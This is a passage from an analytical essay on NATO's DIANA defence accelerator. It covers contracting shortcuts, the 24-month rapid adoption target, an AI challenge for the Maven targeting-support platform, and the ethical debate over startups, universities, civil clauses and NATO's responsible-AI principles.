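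The step that saves the most time rests on a legal argument. Governments normally have to let companies compete for public contracts, to prevent favouritism and overpayment. McSorley and colleagues argue that DIANA's challenge already provides this competition, because companies from across the alliance can bid and evaluators compare them. McSorley therefore insists that DIANA is "a contracting agency" and does not make grants. A company that signs a contract on entering the programme is immediately a supplier, and later orders can build on that contract. However, DIANA's 2024 accounts described the first payments as grants.

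The argument is sensible for a small prototype, but harder to accept for a large order. A DIANA challenge describes a broad problem, and its evaluators choose companies for an accelerator place worth EUR 100,000. A Danish sonar maker might not have bothered to apply. If Portugal then spent EUR 20 million on the Porto firm's sonar without a tender, the Danish company could reasonably object that nobody had held a competition for the EUR 20 million. A challenge that closely describes what a navy wants to buy would weaken this objection. McSorley and his co-authors also recognise that countries interpret common procurement principles differently, so a route that satisfies lawyers in one country may not satisfy those in another.

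The *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which NATO's leaders endorsed on 25 June 2025, foresees Allies jointly buying products that another Ally's innovation body has already selected competitively, "without the need to compete again". Participation is voluntary.

The plan is best known for its target of 24 months from identifying a need to buying a new product and integrating it into the armed forces. Under the plan, allies should generally finish market research in three months, and complete testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible solution. That leaves about nine months for everything else, including the contract. UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* reports that a NATO official called the target achievable.

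DIANA's present schedule would make the plan's two-year deadline difficult to meet. If the two years for the 2026 cohort began with the call in June 2025, they end in June 2027, three to five months after the last companies finish Mission Track. DIANA took six months from opening the call to naming the companies, twice as long as the plan allows for market research.

Whether a project meets the plan's 24-month target depends largely on when the count starts and ends. Hydro International placed Lobster's project within the 24-month cycle, which is correct only if the count begins around the signing of the contract and excludes the two years before it. The plan is also inconsistent about the end point. In one place Allies should have integrated the product within 24 months, and in another they should only have begun to. The target applies "in general" and may vary with the product. Each Ally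 is responsible for meeting it, and the plan includes no penalty for failing to do so.

So far, two Allies have publicly used the Rapid Adoption Service. In December 2025, NATO DIANA (2025) announced a contract on the United Kingdom's behalf with MyLanguage, a Californian company whose software translates speech between 23 languages without a network connection. British military medics are testing the software. In April 2026, DIANA awarded a research contract for Canada to HonuWorx, a Scottish maker of uncrewed undersea systems. HonuWorx will study how to make its system work at greater depths (NATO DIANA, 2026). McSorley counted five opt-in programmes in November 2025 but did not name the countries, so the number of users may be higher.

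Neither contract is a purchase for regular use. But through the service, both suppliers found a customer in a foreign defence ministry, which a small company would struggle to do alone. The contracts also show that an Ally can act while the technology is still developing. However, more than two years after McSorley and his colleagues published their plan for the service, only two of the 32 Allies are known to have used it, a slow start for a service meant to be rapid.

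A further change could help more. In July 2026, according to NATO, Allies agreed to link new innovation challenges, where relevant, to contracting routes identified in advance. If they keep to this, the Porto firm could learn before it applies which navies might buy its sonar and what kind of contract they would use. The NATO document also lists pilot projects under the Action Plan but gives no figure for how long adoption now takes.

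## The ethical dispute over startups and universities in military AI

In April 2026, DIANA opened a competition that addresses many of the complaints about its speed. Companies had two weeks to apply, and DIANA named ten winners in July and planned to hold their final demonstrations by December. The competition also brought DIANA much closer to the use of force than portable generators or water-recycling units do, so it is a good test of the ethical complaint.

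### What DIANA asks of AI companies

The customer for the Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters challenge is Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. Its officers already use Maven Smart System NATO, a platform that combines data from many sources to help them plan operations and select targets. DIANA wrote in *DIANA's Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge* that it wanted AI and related software to add to such platforms. It asked for products at technology readiness level (TRL) 7 or above so that forces could deploy them within months.

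The winners spend the first two months in workshops with officers, including some from Task Force Maven, the team at Allied Command Operations that works on the system. Together they agree on what the software should do and what accreditation it would need. Each company then connects its product to a cloud environment that imitates a platform like Maven, and demonstrates it to commanders. In NATO DIANA (2026), Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, summed up the approach as "we test with the people who fight, and we scale what works". If a command likes the result, it can seek a prototype, and potentially full deployment, through the Rapid Adoption Service. Each company receives EUR 100,000, which must also cover the cloud provider's fees.

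DIANA's application page lists simulation, wargaming and decision-making among the intended uses. The launch announcement, NATO DIANA (2026), and NATO's notice of the winners both add "targeting support". The term could cover tasks ranging from checking whether a building is a hospital to ranking which vehicles to hit first, and neither announcement links it to a particular company. An officer might still make every decision, but would have less time to question a ranked list if a new one arrived every few minutes.

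AI Verse, a French company in the 2025 cohort, works much further from the battlefield. According to Defence Online, it tackles problems with the quality, privacy and labelling of images used to train computer vision models, which recognise objects in pictures. Such images could teach a warehouse robot to recognise a box, but AI Verse has also partnered with Scaleout, another company in the 2025 cohort, to train military models that recognise enemy drones. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains that real combat footage is often too sensitive to move and takes too long to label by hand. The two companies therefore combine artificial images with federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. An engineer improving how the images show fog might not know whether the work would end up in a delivery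 robot or an air-defence system.

The term "dual-use" has to be read very broadly to cover both AI Verse and the Maven challenge. DIANA's annual competition scores proposals partly on dual-use potential. The published criteria for the Maven challenge do not mention it, although DIANA's charter requires every challenge to support the dual-use purpose. In its advice to applicants, NATO DIANA (2026) calls dual use "a strategy" and accepts companies that start with civilian customers, military customers, or both at once. This is a sensible way to think about sales but a poor guide for somebody deciding whether to work on a product, because it describes a company's route to market and not what the technology does.

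### Critics who name DIANA

There is fairly little criticism of DIANA itself. The most substantial is from Ulrich Kühn, Marina Favaro and Neil Renic, who asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whether DIANA would improve or degrade global stability. Kühn's institute in Hamburg summarises the article in IFSH's *DIANA*. The three authors compared DIANA with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose annual budget of USD 3.8 billion was larger than NATO's entire budget of USD 2.7 billion. DIANA would have to choose its technologies carefully, and they wanted it to consider harm to international stability and human security as well as military advantage.

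They drew on their own forecast of the effects of 12 emerging technologies. One example was anti-satellite weapons, which could interfere with the satellites that warn of a missile attack or help control nuclear forces. A government that suddenly lost those satellites might believe a nuclear attack had begun.

This is a good argument for checking a technology's side effects before funding it, but a weaker criticism of what DIANA has done since. None of DIANA's first eight challenges was for anti-satellite weapons, although NATO lists hypersonic systems among DIANA's areas of interest. The Maven challenge raises a milder version of the concern, because an opponent in a crisis may feel more pressure to act first if NATO can plan a strike much faster.

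Opposition in Turin concerned the city's future as much as DIANA itself. In a 2022 Italian article for L'Indipendente, *Torino diventerà il nuovo polo tecnologico militare della NATO*, Giorgia Audiello argued that DIANA's accelerator site would help turn Turin, the old car-making capital, into a "city of arms". The site was due to move in 2026 to a new aerospace district, which it would share with a Politecnico di Torino campus and the defence contractor Leonardo. Audiello expected the programme to feed an arms race that would mainly profit the arms industry.

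The article is weak evidence of a local movement against DIANA. The student protest it describes was against a Politecnico conference with aerospace companies, and the campaign groups' report it cites is about the European Union's defence spending. Audiello also treats the NATO Innovation Fund as part of DIANA. Her concern about a university sharing a site with arms companies is better supported. NATO DIANA's *DualTech by Takeoff* (2025) lists universities and large defence contractors among the Turin site's partners. The startups it features are reassuring examples, including Zelim, whose AI finds people lost at sea, and InEMSens, whose AI detects buried explosives.

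Laryssa McGlashon, a junior research fellow, wrote about the startup Neuroverse in the NATO Association of Canada's *Is NATO Ready for the Brain Battlefield?*. Neuroverse, part of the cohort that DIANA announced in 2025, makes wearable brain interfaces that detect cognitive and emotional states. A headset could warn a pilot of exhaustion before a crash, but it could also show a commander which soldiers are frightened, and a soldier may not be free to take it off. McGlashon warned of intrusive monitoring and the misuse of neural data. In her view, NATO is alert to enemies who try to influence people's minds, but treats its own neurotechnology mostly as a way to improve performance.

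She wanted NATO to set ethical limits early and protect mental privacy, partly because she expects China to set the norms if NATO doesn't. She didn't argue that DIANA should have rejected Neuroverse. Her criticism is of NATO's rules, but DIANA's competitions would be an obvious place to apply better ones. NATO DIANA's *2024 DIANA Challenge Programme* (2024) invited companies to use neuroscience to monitor soldiers' psychological stress. Its surveillance challenge included respect for privacy and human rights among the aims, but its health challenge did not, although brain signals are at least as private as camera images.

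### Civil clauses and the objections behind them

The dispute over military research at universities is much older than DIANA. The accelerator involves universities through its test centres, and its European office opened in 2023 at Imperial College London, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Deputy Secretary General Opens DIANA’s European Regional Office*.

More than 70 German universities and research institutions have a civil clause, a voluntary commitment to do research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces the first one to the Technical University of Berlin. The university had helped develop the V2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp, and the occupying powers banned military research there when it reopened in 1946. Its senate reaffirmed the commitment in 1991.

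These civil clauses are now under pressure. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that prohibits them and pushes universities to cooperate with the army. In the same year, the directors of DESY, a physics research centre, asked whether it should still exclude military research, and opponents started a petition. Critics of the clauses also argue that a ban on military research may violate the freedom of research protected by the German constitution. Defenders reply that researchers are not free either if a shortage of money pushes them towards military funding. The Academy of Media Arts Cologne, however, has had a civil clause since 2024.

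Defenders of civil clauses worry that the dual-use label will blur the line between civilian and military research. Companies that enter DIANA can hardly be deceived, since they apply to a NATO body, but researchers whose earlier work they use could be. For example, a physicist in Porto might write an algorithm that picks out the sound of escaping gas. Her university might license it to the sonar firm, which enters DIANA two years later. Nobody has lied to her, but she may first hear of the navy's interest from a press release. A civil clause might not help, because it covers the university's research and not necessarily what a separate company does with the results.

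Rees (2026) describes the same gap in *Defence Research in European Universities*, a paper for the League of European Research Universities, whose 24 members include Imperial. The paper sets out the conflicts without taking a side. Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, explains that spinouts and licences let a university contribute to defence without taking money from a defence ministry. Research often reaches the armed forces through contractors, which can hide its final use. Rees wants universities to have explicit rules for licences, shares in spinouts, and companies whose customers become more military over time.

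Another objection is that defence money steers research. Rees describes how this can happen without any single decision that looks important. A university takes a grant for cybersecurity, and each renewal emphasises defence a little more. The university builds secure rooms and hires staff with security clearances, and soon many people's jobs depend on the next military grant. This argument is persuasive for large, repeated funding, but much less so for DIANA, whose testing money in 2024 averaged less than EUR 6,000 for each of the more than 180 test centres then in its network. DIANA is far more likely to change a startup's direction, as it did with Lobster Robotics, and it does so openly.

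Secrecy also matters more for universities than for startups. The funder usually decides what is classified, and can do so after the research has started. A young scientist may then have nothing to publish before being considered for promotion. Export controls can similarly restrict civilian work. In one of Rees's examples, they apply to a technique for reading medical scans because it could also help with reconnaissance. A startup would keep much of its work confidential anyway, so DIANA does little harm to open science when it funds a finished product. The harm would be greater if university test centres began to accept work that their own researchers could not discuss.

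The objection about later use applies most directly to DIANA. DIANA takes no rights over a company's intellectual property, but owning an invention does not let a company control how customers use it. The Porto firm could keep every patent on its sonar while a navy uses the device to find a submarine. A licence could in theory restrict some uses, but a startup with five weeks of cash has too little bargaining power to impose such terms on a navy.

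### The case for taking part

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best reason to reconsider these objections. Democracies need the means to defend themselves, and drones, sensors and software are now a large part of those means. The moral case for civil clauses rests largely on the history of universities that served an aggressor. Researchers in Estonia, which borders Russia, have good reason to worry more about being attacked than about serving an aggressor.

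In the collection by Altmann and colleagues, the historians Mark Walker and Monika Renneberg note that Hitler also presented rearmament as a way for Germany to protect itself, and that most German scientists went along with it. The comparison is a fair warning against taking governments at their word, but it is little help to a democracy that has watched a neighbour being invaded.

DIANA's supporters face a harder problem because the argument from Ukraine justifies only some military uses. An engineer might be willing to help Estonia detect Russian drones but object to another Ally using the same software in a war of choice. Because DIANA helps companies sell across the alliance, the engineer cannot easily agree to one use and refuse the other.

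Supporters also argue that somebody will build military AI anyway, and that careful people should be among them. Rees calls this "critical engagement" and contrasts it with the "clean hands" of those who keep their distance. On this view, refusal leaves the work to suppliers who may be less accountable. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. If others will readily do the work, one laboratory's refusal does little harm to the country's defence. Taking part helps only if the careful people can influence the product, for example by insisting on more tests before a command deploys it. A startup with six months and EUR 100,000 to impress that command has little power to demand them.

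Supporters can say that nobody has to take part. A professor can decline a defence grant and keep working on something else. Refusing is harder in a startup because of how DIANA wants products developed. McSorley and colleagues write that companies should avoid splitting a product into civilian and military versions for as long as possible, so that one team builds the best base version "without regard to end use". This saves money and makes production easier to expand, but an employee who objects has no civilian half of the project to move to and must persuade the company or leave.

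Universities can contribute to defence without hosting a test centre. In Finland, according to Rees, they do so mainly by educating people for critical jobs. The main worry at Finland's research universities is that politicians undervalue open research as a source of security. There is less concern that military priorities will displace it.

### Which safeguards are binding

International humanitarian law is binding, and NATO affirms that it applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. But it mainly governs how armed forces fight, so it gives little guidance on which companies DIANA should fund.

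Export controls are binding too. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation and national laws set precise criteria for controlled technologies, and the rules can depend on the partner, the topic and the intended use. They could stop a company from sending sensitive software to a hostile state, but they do little about how the company's own government uses it. Rees points out that the difficult cases often fall outside these laws, in research that interests defence planners but is not on any control list.

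NATO's rules for AI are softer, because they are a political promise rather than a treaty. In 2021, Allies adopted six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO and its members "commit" to them for AI that they develop or consider deploying, which would include additions to Maven. NATO describes the principles as a baseline for its members, some of which have their own.

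NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice. Each NATO member names a representative, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. NATO calls the board a forum for Allies, which suggests it has much less power than a regulator that can block a product. Its first task was to develop a certification standard to help companies and institutions check that their AI projects follow the principles. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline. It is unclear whether NATO finished the standard, and DIANA's public description of the Maven challenge mentions neither the standard nor the board.

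In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO recalls the six principles and calls it vital to use new AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. According to Army Technology's *Nato unveils new AI strategy amid rising security concerns*, closer ties with DIANA and others should help create AI that follows the principles. Speed and responsibility are compatible in theory, but companies have limited time for both. A company in the Maven challenge that finds in month five that its model fails on unusual data must choose between fixing the problem and preparing the demonstration.

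DIANA's ethical commitments are general. In its 2024 call, it promised to strive for solutions that are "effective, ethical and accountable". None of the selection criteria it published for the 2027 cohort mentions ethics, although one of them, "DIANA suitability", is undefined. Its advice to applicants ends with ten questions that a proposal should answer, none of them about ethics. Evaluators may still consider ethics under another heading, and the terms and conditions that companies accept could include ethical duties. But DIANA does not tell applicants that a product could fail on ethical grounds. Enforcement would also be a problem, since an organisation that struggled to check companies' invoices might struggle to check how their models handle personal data.

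### DIANA's own answers

In TNW's *How NATO is turning to startups to outpace its rivals* (2025), Jyoti Hirani-Driver, now DIANA's acting head, argued for bringing in civilian companies. She said some startups do "amazing things in the civilian world" without realising how valuable they could be to defence, and that DIANA helps them "make that leap". Armed forces get a wider choice of talent and better technology, and companies get a second source of income. She also argued that the alliance cannot rely on large contractors alone. When DIANA launched the Maven challenge a year later, she said better and faster decisions would strengthen collective defence and protect citizens.

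This is a good answer to anyone who thinks NATO could manage without civilian technology, but not to people who know their work could be useful to armed forces and have decided against such use. Hirani-Driver treats the distance between civilian startups and defence as a lack of information, but for supporters of civil clauses it is often a choice. She did not address an employee's right to refuse, a company's loss of control over later use, or the risk of an arms race in either statement. DIANA's most direct reply on surveillance is still the line about privacy and human rights in its 2024 call, one of eight aims that a solution "may" pursue.
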